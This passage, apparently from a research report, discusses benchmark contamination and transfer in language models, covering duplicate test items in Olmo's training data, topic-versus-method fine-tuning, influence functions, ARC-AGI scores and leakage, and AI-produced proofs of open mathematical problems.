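| | Unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The model with clean data is the control. Compared with this control, altered versions raised Olmo's score by 16.9 points on the seen half and 11.4 on the unseen half, a transfer ratio of 0.67. The ratio is 0.75 for both Qwen models. With exact copies, it is 0.01 for Olmo, 0.17 for Qwen3 and 0.31 for Qwen3.5. The two Qwen models evidently memorised the copied mysteries, but Qwen3.5 still improved as much on new mysteries with exact copies as with altered versions.

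The draft's abstract gives a gain of 13 to 19 points on unseen items, but its text gives 10 to 11. The choice of control explains the difference. The larger figures roughly match the improvement over scores before training, and part of that improvement also occurred with clean data.

The number of passes also matters. After five passes, the Olmo model trained on altered versions scored 56.5 percent on the unseen half and the clean model scored 57.4, so the altered versions had made no difference. Over the next five passes, the first model's score rose to 62.4 and the clean model's fell to 51.0. About half of the final gap therefore comes from the clean model's decline, perhaps because it trained too much on the same examples. The gap for Qwen3.5 was steadier, at 12.6 points after five passes and 11.4 after ten.

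The February version reported a similar experiment with a less consistent result. Its text puts the contaminated Olmo model ahead of the clean one by 12 points on seen items and 5.6 on unseen items, but the scores in its table give 66.4 − 50.0 = 16.4 and 54.4 − 50.0 = 4.4. The table shows no gain for Qwen3 on unseen items, where the contaminated model scored 52.0 percent and the clean one 53.6. Spiesberger and colleagues described that run as noisy and the evidence on unseen items as mixed. The new runs establish the direction of the effect fairly well, but its size clearly depends on how the model is trained.

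It is doubtful that the dose is typical. Spiesberger and colleagues derived it from MBPP, where 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of texts were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 texts for each problem. If each of MBPP's 427 problems had its own duplicates at that rate, they would make up 17 percent of the corpus, which is implausible for a collection of mostly web pages. The average may give too much weight to the small fine-tuning datasets, which contain many programming exercises. The search found only a few duplicates per CodeForces problem among roughly 350 million texts. With four versions of each mystery and ten passes, the model was also trained on each mystery 40 times.

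However, many developers now generate rewordings of useful training material, which could produce higher rates of paraphrased test items than any in Olmo's corpus. Outsiders can't tell how common this is for the benchmarks that matter most.

### From a 7B model to the frontier

The experiment can't show how the effect changes with model size, because all three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The largest companies train on more text, over 30 trillion tokens in one case, and their corpora probably contain more duplicates. Their models also have less room to improve. Opus 4.5 already solves 91.6 percent of the mysteries, so training on duplicates could add at most 8.4 points, compared with the 22 Olmo gained. A stronger model might also learn something more general from the same duplicates, as Olmo seems to have done with the MBPP tasks.

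The study also doesn't estimate how many points of any published score come from duplicates. To find out, someone would have to remove the duplicates from Olmo's data and retrain the model. Repeating the whole training process for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think would cost about $2.75 million at the prices Ettinger and colleagues assume. But much of the suspect material is in the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning took only about nine days.

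Some researchers would not mind if the answer were large, because a model will still be useful for common tasks if developers can cover all of them in training. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid view, but want developers who hold it to say so, because benchmark scores are usually presented as evidence of how a model handles problems it has not practised. Spiesberger and colleagues also doubt that even perfect coverage of known tasks would be equivalent to coping with new ones.

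They warn against reading their paper as a debunking of language models, which could make people complacent about AI's near-term effects. They think benchmark gains are partly shallow but not illusory. They add that it would be unfair to conclude Olmo is unusually contaminated, since they could search its corpus only because its developers had published it. A company that keeps its training data secret avoids the risk of such embarrassment, but outsiders can't find its mistakes for it, as they did for Olmo's developers with the ZebraLogic puzzles.

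## Fine-tuning on a topic or on a method: which one carries over

Training on murder mysteries helped Olmo 3 with new ones, but the scores could not show how much of the gain came from sharing an answer format, a kind of story or a way of reasoning. Researchers can learn more by choosing training problems that share one of these features with the test but not another. In mathematics, they can separate a problem's topic from the method that solves it.

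### Same topic or same method

The three problems in this table are invented.

| Problem | Topic | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers 1 to 10 are on a board. Each move erases two numbers and writes their sum minus 1. What number is left after nine moves? | Combinatorics | Invariant | 46 |
| Twelve people meet, and each shakes hands with exactly five others. How many handshakes are there? | Combinatorics | Double counting | 30 |
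| Ann has three coins and Ben has seven. They bet one coin at a time on a fair toss until one of them has all ten. What is the probability that Ann wins? | Probability | Invariant | 0.3 |

An invariant is a quantity that stays the same throughout a process. On the board, each move lowers both the total and the count of numbers by 1, so the total minus the count stays at 55 − 10 = 45. When one number is left, the count is 1, so that number must be 46. In the coin game, the bets are fair, so Ann's expected number of coins stays at 3. She ends with ten coins or none, so her chance of getting all ten is 0.3. Double counting means counting the same thing in two ways. Twelve people with five handshakes each make 60, but that counts every handshake twice, so there are 30 handshakes.

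The board problem therefore has the same topic as the handshakes and the same method as the coin game. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) asked whether practice on the same topic or the same method helps a language model more. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, write 2,000 problems with worked solutions, 500 for each combination of these two topics and two methods. They then fine-tuned five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 450 problems from one combination at a time.

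For example, they tested two copies of a model on combinatorics problems solved with invariants. One copy had been trained on probability problems solved with invariants, and the other on combinatorics problems solved by double counting. They used each group as the test in turn and ran all the training three times with different random seeds. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the four test groups. The last column comes from a second set of 800 problems, which crossed number theory and geometry with two other methods. One was the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two), and the other was counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them.

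| Model | Before training | Same method, other topic | Same topic, other method | Advantage of same method | Advantage in second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 32.6 | 42.5 | 26.3 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 2.0 | 19.3 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 14.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.7 | 13.2 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.8 | 11.7 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 13.0 |

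Practice with the same method did better in all 40 comparisons (five models on eight test groups). The average advantage was 10.8 points in the first set and 14.3 in the second.

Rotating the test group guards against the possibility that one method makes better training material. In the first set, the advantage averaged 15.8 points when the test required invariants and 5.9 when it required double counting. Invariant problems may be about 5 points better as practice for anything. That would add 5 points to the advantage when the test requires invariants, because the same-method model trained on them, and subtract 5 when it requires double counting, because the same-topic model trained on them. The two effects cancel in the average.

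Four of the models solved almost nothing before training, possibly because they didn't give answers in the required form. But format alone can't explain why the same-method copies gained 11 to 17 points and the same-topic copies only 2 to 7, because both learned from solutions in the same form. The same-method gain also grew with more training problems, from 9.7 points with 150 to 13.3 with 450, while the same-topic gain stayed at about 2.

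Qwen was the only model that could already solve many of the problems, and same-topic practice lowered its score by 6.3 points. It may have learned to count a quantity in two ways where it should have looked for an invariant, but nobody checked which methods the trained models used. In the second set, even same-method practice sometimes hurt. On geometry problems that required the pigeonhole principle, Qwen's score fell from 65.5 to 61.8 percent after same-method practice and to 36.7 percent after same-topic practice. For a model that is already competent, practicing the right method may sometimes only do less damage than practicing the topic.

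Goudarzi and colleagues do not report how a model does on the test after practice that shares neither its topic nor its method, so we can't rule out that a shared topic contributed nothing.

### Whether similar wording explains it

The same-topic problems looked more like the test than the same-method problems did. By embedding similarity, the closest same-topic problem scored 0.739 on average and the closest same-method problem 0.705. In the second set, the figures were 0.727 and 0.544. A developer who chose training data by comparing problem texts would usually have chosen the less useful problems.

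The one exception was combinatorics with invariants, where 53 percent of problems had their closest match in the same-method group and 47 percent in the same-topic group. Combinatorics with invariants also had the largest advantage, 19.5 points, so similar wording may have helped.

Goudarzi and colleagues compared only the problem statements, although the models learned from the solutions. This is a larger gap in the evidence, because two solutions that use an invariant probably share phrases such as "this quantity never changes", whatever the topic. The problems within each group were also much alike, with an average similarity of 0.898 between closest neighbours. The generator seems to have reused a limited number of templates, so the models may have transferred a few set procedures rather than a full understanding of invariants.

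### Who decides what the method is

Many problems can be solved by more than one method, so a problem's method label depends on which solution is used. If researchers had assigned the labels after seeing which practice helped, the result would be circular.

Goudarzi and colleagues labelled the problems by method before training any models. The generator solved each problem eight more times without instructions on which method to use. Three other language models then labelled the methods in these solutions, and a problem stayed in the set only if all three agreed. The label therefore describes how a strong model tends to solve the problem without such instructions. The test scored only final answers, so a model could use any method.

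The labellers had to know the solutions, but this alone doesn't make the result circular, because someone can know how to solve the handshake problem without knowing whether practice on it will help another model with the board. The filter does make the experiment less realistic, because it discards problems with several natural methods, which are common in ordinary benchmarks. The five trained models may also have solved the problems differently from the generator.

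In a companion study, *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026), eight models solved 3,800 problems, and the researchers measured activity inside each model as it reprocessed its own solutions. A program then grouped the solutions by similar activity, without using labels. A single topic label dominated 37 percent of these groups, compared with 82 percent when the program grouped the solutions by their wording. Two AI judges found a specific shared method in 77 to 82 percent of the activity groups, but in only 6 to 11 percent of random mixtures.

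One group included a problem about sines and one about isosceles triangles because the model had solved both by writing equations and eliminating variables. But that description fits much of school mathematics. The judges also never rated the groups formed by wording, whose problems might have shared methods too. And solving two problems in a similar way does not show that practice on one would improve the other.

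### From a maze to a railway

*The Generalization Spectrum*, the study of 64 programming problems, separates the shared features more finely. Zhang and colleagues defined distance by what a test problem still has in common with the training problem, and removed one shared feature at each step. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points a model with no extra training gained from seeing the original problem and its solution in its prompt.

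| Test | Still shared with the original | Similarity of the problem texts | Gain with the example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | Everything | 1.00 | +40 |
| Solution in C++ instead of Python | Story, task and family of algorithms | 1.00 | +33 |
| New story | Task and family of algorithms | 0.51 | +35 |
| Different problem | Family of algorithms | 0.37 | −7 |
| Unconnected problem | Nothing by design | 0.35 | −12 |

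In one original problem, a girl must cross a maze two cells wide while cells turn to lava and back, and the program has to report after each change whether she can still get across. The same program solves the version with a new story, in which a maintenance trolley travels on two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen.

When the story changed, the model fine-tuned by imitation lost its whole gain, while the one fine-tuned by reinforcement learning kept part of its gain. GPT-5.2 classified the failed attempts and found that, on the original problems, the untrained model chose the wrong algorithm 116 times and the imitating model 62 times. On the new stories, the counts were 177 for the untrained model, 172 for the imitating model and 125 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The imitating model apparently lost its gain because it had learned which algorithm went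 with which story.

Gick and Holyoak's students had a similar difficulty: they remembered the story about the general but did not think of it when they read about the tumour. A hint could show whether the imitating model still had the algorithm, but Zhang and colleagues gave hints at test time only to the model with the example in its prompt. A hint that the new problem had the same solution logic raised that model's success on new stories from 64 to 72 percent, and adding an outline of the algorithm raised it to 80 percent.

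With hints during training, reinforcement learning reached 60 percent on the original problems after 60 or 70 steps instead of 170, but the model then did worse on the two most distant tests. This fits Charney and Reder's proposal that learners also need practice in recognising when to use a procedure.

Reinforcement learning also helped no more with problems from the same family of algorithms than with unconnected ones. The families were broad, such as "data structures" and "mathematics", and two problems can have the same label without sharing any useful steps. The maze problem, for example, was paired with one about the fewest buses needed between two cities. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, the shared methods were narrow enough to specify much of the solution.

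The apparent general improvement on unconnected problems may not be robust. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 training problems, and again with another model. Both times, reinforcement learning kept its lead on the nearer tests, but all the methods did about equally well on the two most distant ones.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

Models learn most of their mathematics in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, where nobody has sorted the problems by method. To find out whether one document mattered, researchers would have to remove it, retrain the model and see whether a given answer became less likely. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a model with a single parameter, the estimate would be

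influence = (push of the document × effect on the answer) ÷ resistance

The push is how strongly the document moves the parameter during training. The effect is how much the log-probability of the answer rises for each unit the parameter moves, and the resistance is how strongly the rest of the training data pulls the parameter back. With a push of 2, an effect of 3 and a resistance of 6, the influence is 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. A document that pushes equally hard the other way has an influence of −1. In a real model, billions of parameters affect each other, and researchers can only approximate the resistance.

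In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this technique to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55 percent of factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. For reasoning questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the figures were 7 percent and zero.

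The influential documents did contain procedures. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included some that explained the formula for the slope of a line through two points, (y₂ − y₁) ÷ (x₂ − x₁), or put it into code. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, but usually not questions that required another kind of calculation. One would expect this pattern if transfer depends on specific identical elements, but not if it depends on a general faculty of reasoning. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly lacked the pattern, although Ruis and colleagues found that some of the pattern came from the format of the written steps.

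They searched only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed rarer documents with the worked answers. They thought this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain documents with the steps for many of the arithmetic questions, and those documents did not rank highly.

### What later work found

Other researchers have questioned the technique itself. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that it performed poorly in most settings. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, objected that studies such as Ruis and colleagues' had not verified that high-scoring pretraining documents had the properties that mattered. They trained small models with and without sentences that contained a chosen fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. The high-scoring sentences were relevant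 on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, checked influence scores by removing data and retraining. They trained small models from scratch on web text and generated arithmetic, which included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The larger model still solved all 200 test problems that used the same operations in the new order, such as 7 + 45 = 52 and then 52 × 3 = 156.

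When Lee and colleagues removed training data, influence scores for a full training run hardly predicted the effect, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.22. The scores predicted the effect much better over stretches of 100 training steps, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues estimated influence differently from Ruis and colleagues, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it is a reason not to rely on the rankings alone.

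Removing whole categories of data gave clearer evidence. When the model was just starting to solve the test problems, Lee and colleagues continued its training without any worked examples, and it ended up solving none of the 200. When they instead removed the same amount of data at random, it solved 148, and when they removed only isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, it solved 126. But only the worked examples had the same format as the test, so removing them took away both the format and the procedure. Format mattered a great deal. Models that solved up to 99 percent of simple problems in a familiar notation solved at most 2 percent when the same problems were in ordinary English.

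Earlier practice can also speed up later learning even if it doesn't raise any score at first, as Thorndike and Woodworth suspected. Lee and colleagues gave the same arithmetic training to a model previously trained only on computer code and to one trained only on web text. The code model then solved 130 of the 200 problems and the web-text model solved 26. Models trained without arithmetic had solved none. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that brief initial training on abstract, structured data improves later training on language, code and mathematics.

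However, the benefit of code is disputed. Ruis and colleagues found that code was overrepresented among both the documents that helped reasoning most and those that hurt it most. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated standalone programs from text that mixes code with explanations. In their experiments, including the standalone programs lowered mathematics scores by about 14 percent overall, while structured, step-by-step mathematical material raised scores on hard problems. Leaving out the programs also made room for more mathematics in the training data, which must account for some of the difference.

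Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, estimated the influence of training examples during fine-tuning. Examples from the same field had the most influence, but hard mathematics problems also helped with programming. When they replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 20 percent. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain was three more correct answers.

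### Between a copied answer and a general skill

A model can learn about invariants from coin games and then solve the board problem without having seen the answer or become better at everything. The invariant is both an identical element in Thorndike's sense and what a mathematics teacher would call a skill. Evaluators who must choose between "overlap" and "general skill" therefore miss the most likely explanation for many gains, which is that the model learned a specific method that the training and test problems share.

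Thorndike's theory correctly predicts the result of the mathematics experiment if overlap means shared procedures, but not if it means similar text, because the problems that looked more like the test were worse practice. The researchers had labelled the procedures before training, which answers the circularity objection better than Thorndike could. But the labels predict only which practice will help more, not by how much, which Singley and Anderson tried to predict with production rules.

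A developer who finds no similar problems in the training data has not shown that a benchmark gain is general, because the model may have practised the same methods on other topics. To check, the developer could write two sets of new test problems, one that requires different methods on the benchmark's topics and one that requires the same methods on different topics. If the gain disappears on the first set but survives on the second, the model has learned the methods, and the gain should extend about as far as those methods are useful.

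## Unseen puzzles and open problems: tests whose answers were not in the training data

New mathematics problems still require methods that appeared in a model's training data. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles that he hoped no amount of practice would help solve. Test designers can also rule out stored answers by using problems that nobody has solved.

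### Puzzles meant to defeat practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a high score on a known task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can give a machine almost any level of skill at the task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have used some general ability to learn it, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program may be unable to do anything else. Chollet also objected to giving machines ordinary intelligence tests, since developers can study the questions and program in a solution they worked out themselves. A fair test would contain only tasks that were new to both the system and its developers.

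Each of his puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the grids have three rows of three cells, and every row of the first grid contains one grey cell. The position of the grey cell (left, middle or right) determines which of three colours fills that row in the second grid. The answer counts only if every cell is correct.

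The format resembles Raven's matrices, but the solver draws the answer instead of choosing it, and every puzzle has its own rule. The puzzles require no language and assume only ideas that small children have, such as that objects persist and can be counted. In Thorndike's terms, Chollet wanted each puzzle to share only these elements with the solver's past experience. He did not expect practice on the 400 public training puzzles to make people better at the others, though he had not tested this.

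### From 3 percent to 95.8

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but combines several rules in one puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. The table gives percentage scores for some of the models ARC Prize has tested.

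| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 53.0 | 3.0 | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.5 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.9 |
| November 2026 | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

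The o3 scores come from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), which treats scores below 5 percent on that version of the benchmark as noise. Eighteen months later, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle had been solved by at least two people, but people succeeded on only 66 percent of the test items they attempted.

ARC-AGI-3 measures how few moves a player needs. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, defines the score on each level as

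level score = (human moves ÷ model moves)²

with a cap for models that need far fewer moves than people. A model that takes twice as many moves as a typical person scores 25 percent, so a low score does not always mean that the model failed to finish. GPT-5.6 would have scored 7.7 percent if it had completed every level with 3.6 times as many moves as people.

The scores also depend on what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it decides to write down. An adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with the adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 and 100 percent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain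 Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The table gives the higher figure for each model. OpenAI defends the adapted setup as matching how it trains and deploys its models. Each model played the same hidden games in both setups, so these gaps of about 37 and 30 points can't come from extra practice.

Skill with the static grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 carried over poorly to the games of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 had nearly mastered the puzzles but scored only 7.8 percent on the games. OpenAI found that two settings had held its models back and that changing them tripled their scores, but tripling 7.8 percent would still give only about 23 percent. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had a gap almost as wide in November. The games require exploration, which the puzzles don't, so a model could be good at finding rules and still do badly. In that case, a high score on the puzzles measures something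 narrower than a general ability to cope with new tasks.

### Copied answers and practised puzzles

ARC Prize keeps two sets of puzzles hidden for each newer version of its benchmark. It guards the fully private set closely and uses it for competitions. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which means sending the puzzles to the companies' computers. A company that broke the rules could record the puzzles and solve them later, but it could not find the answers on the web. Without such a leak, a model cannot solve the hidden puzzles by copying answers.

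Repeated scoring can also reveal information about hidden puzzles. Between 2020 and 2024, competitors received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Someone who keeps only the changes that raise the score gradually fits a program to those puzzles without seeing them. Chollet and colleagues called this a substantial risk, but it may have done less harm than they feared. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that rankings on public competition scoreboards predicted the rankings on hidden data well.

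Practice on similar puzzles is a more serious problem because keeping the test secret doesn't prevent it. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles in the same format, solve them and check the solutions with a program. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process until it has covered millions of puzzles. In 2019 Chollet advised test designers to avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new examples at will, which is why people wrote the ARC puzzles by hand. But by 2025 researchers had published programs that generate endless variations of the public puzzles. The team that won that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition, with a score of 24 percent, relied heavily on artificial puzzles.

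ARC-AGI-2's design may have made such practice more useful. Its designers wanted a score on one evaluation set to predict the score on another, so they matched the public and hidden sets closely enough that average human success differed by at most one percentage point. If the sets also use similar rules, a model that has practised on a million variations of the public puzzles is well prepared for the hidden ones.

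Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, think that frontier models have had this kind of preparation, deliberately or not. Their evidence is a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the puzzles as grids of digits, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Its reasoning still used ARC's colour code, including "Target is Green (3)" and calling the digit 6 magenta, so the model had evidently recognised the format.

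This proves familiarity with ARC but doesn't prove much practice, since anyone can learn the colour code from a single page about ARC. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much the familiarity helped. There is also more direct evidence of exposure, because the developers of o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained them on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. This broke no rule, because ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training.

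A tiny program called CompressARC gives some idea of how many puzzles can be solved without practice on other puzzles. It starts from random numbers and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved at least 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2. It is an imperfect baseline, because its designers may have built useful assumptions about grids into it.

### Measuring what two games share

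ARC Prize designed the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones. It published 25 games and withheld 110, which share few mechanics with the public set. According to ARC Prize, one competitor found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the official score.

The designers also used a practical test of novelty, in which two games were too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs joined together. This test resembles Singley and Anderson's count of shared rules, and the designers applied it before any model had played. But the threshold is very lenient. If each game needs a program of 200 lines and the two programs share 180 of them, the joint program needs 220 lines. That is only 45 percent shorter than the combined 400, so the games count as distinct although they share nine-tenths of their rules.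 If both programs are already as short as possible, the test can reject only games that are nearly identical.

A trial with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that transfer between games can be very uneven. ARC Prize hired researchers to write strategies for the model using three public games, then tried the strategies on the rest. The model's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one game but stayed at 0 in another. Neither game was among the original three, so the strategy apparently transferred to one new game and not at all to the other, a difference that an average over many games would have hidden.

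GPT-6 Astra, with the adapted setup, needed fewer moves than the median player on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games the models could win. Two explanations fit this result. The model may work out unfamiliar games quickly, or it may have practised on thousands of similar games. As Thorndike and Woodworth noted, the effect of practice may appear only in how fast someone learns the next task. Many of the human players had presumably played video games before, too.

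### Solving a puzzle and knowing its rule

A model that produces the correct grid may not be able to use the puzzle's rule in other ways. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave five models the example grids from 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and asked them to use each rule in five other ways. The models had to write a program for the rule, say which of five new pairs of grids followed it, make up a pair of their own, repair a faulty pair, and find a possible input grid for a given output grid. The models solved 63 to 89 percent of the ordinary puzzles but managed all five uses for only 21 to 58 percent.

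Part of that drop comes from requiring five passes instead of one. A model with an 80 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests will pass all five only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). Beger and colleagues therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had once managed all five uses. The model failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials with five different uses, and in 20.2 percent of trials with five attempts at the same use. Most of the failures on these puzzles could thus reflect general unreliability, with only about 5 percentage points reflecting a rule that works in one use and not in another.

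The models did much worse on 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues had written by hand, managing all five uses for only 1 to 8 percent. Practice on the public puzzles may have helped the models before, but the new puzzles were probably also harder. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, and they did not measure how well people handle the five uses. They also ran most models with little time to reason, and all five models date from before the large gains of mid-2026.

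### Problems without a known answer

Open research problems rule out copying more firmly than a private test set does, because there is no answer to leak. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about the corners of polyhedra, shapes with flat sides in three or more dimensions. Getting from one corner of a cube to the opposite corner means walking along three edges. The original Hirsch conjecture held that the number of edges needed to get between two corners is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, which for the cube is 6 − 3 = 3.

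Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010 (his web page *The Hirsch conjecture* lists his lectures on it). But the known counterexamples exceeded the limit only slightly, so it remained plausible that the number of edges is at most some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. The AI system disproved this weaker version. Sophie Huiberts reported the result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* and Gil Kalai in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (both November 2026). The disproof passed a check in Lean, a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from the previous ones.

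In February, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) had proved a related conjecture, in which paths may also cut through the interior of the shape. A model could have learned from this proof but could not have turned it into a disproof by changing a few words.

On the same day, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The school method for multiplying two matrices, or square tables of numbers, with n rows takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling n multiplies it by only about 4.8. Decades of research had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). A model that repeated the common opinion in its training data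 would have given the wrong answer. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again. The November paper adds the proof that no method can do better, and OpenAI has formalised the exponent in Lean.

Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. A problem labeled "open" may also have been solved already. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions that were already in the literature but missing from his list (Live in the Future, 2026). Such a mistake is much less likely with a conjecture as closely watched as polynomial Hirsch.

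Some open problems are also easier than they sound. Of roughly 50 Erdős problems that people and AI systems solved in early 2026, several were no harder than a challenging homework exercise, according to The Decoder. These easier ones may have stayed open mainly because few people had tried them.

### New results from old methods

The rank record for elliptic curves is a clear case of an old method leading to a new answer. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. From two solutions in fractions one can usually calculate a third, and the curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to produce all the others. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) that the searches used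 a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

A model could not have copied these curves from its training data, because nobody had found them yet. But the technique had been public for twenty years. In Thorndike's terms, the new searches share a procedure with the old ones, though the results differ. A problem can therefore easily have an unseen answer and still share a large element with earlier problems, as happened when models reused a practised method on a different topic.

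For the Hirsch and matrix proofs, the same question is harder to answer. Someone would have to look for earlier uses of every important step in each proof. For an earlier group of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* provides some material for this, including a model's account of its thinking on each problem. Such an account may mention a known theorem, but a model could also use a method without naming its source.

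A developer's knowledge can matter as well. OpenAI's model also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can produce infinite speeds. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing which method he and Levent Alpöge had used on a related one. OpenAI denies this. In general, telling a model which method to try gives it a stronger hint than Gick and Holyoak gave their students, even if no one knows the answer yet.

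These proofs rule out a memorised answer, but they could still share elements with the training data, since human mathematicians also build new proofs mostly from known methods. Thorndike and Woodworth claimed in 1901 only that practice spreads where two tasks have something in common. A proof that combines ten familiar techniques in an order nobody had tried is compatible with that claim. It is also an achievement, because nobody else had managed to choose and combine the right techniques. A proof with an unprecedented step would be harder for the theory to explain, but a defender could always point to some very general habit, such as looking for counterexamples, as the shared element.

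One proof is also weak evidence of how widely the skill extends. To estimate that, a company would have to name a set of open problems in advance and report both failures and successes. Each problem can serve as a test only once. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain functions are reversible, fits into a single social media post, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Any model trained on that post could repeat the counterexample.

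### Whether competitions solve the problem

Sculley and colleagues argue that competitions are the best way to evaluate AI because they provide a steady supply of new tasks, and many teams attempt each task during the same limited period, before its answers can spread. All but one of them work for Kaggle, a company that runs such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But they have long experience of how tests leak. In a Kaggle competition to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organisers processed the files in order of their correct labels, and competitors could read the answers from the file dates.

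Sculley and colleagues propose a strict rule that a test counts as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model. By that standard, ARC Prize's semi-private sets leaked the first time anyone tested a commercial model on them. Other researchers then can't repeat a test, because nobody may use it again. Sculley and colleagues accept this and would rather repeat the procedure with new tasks.

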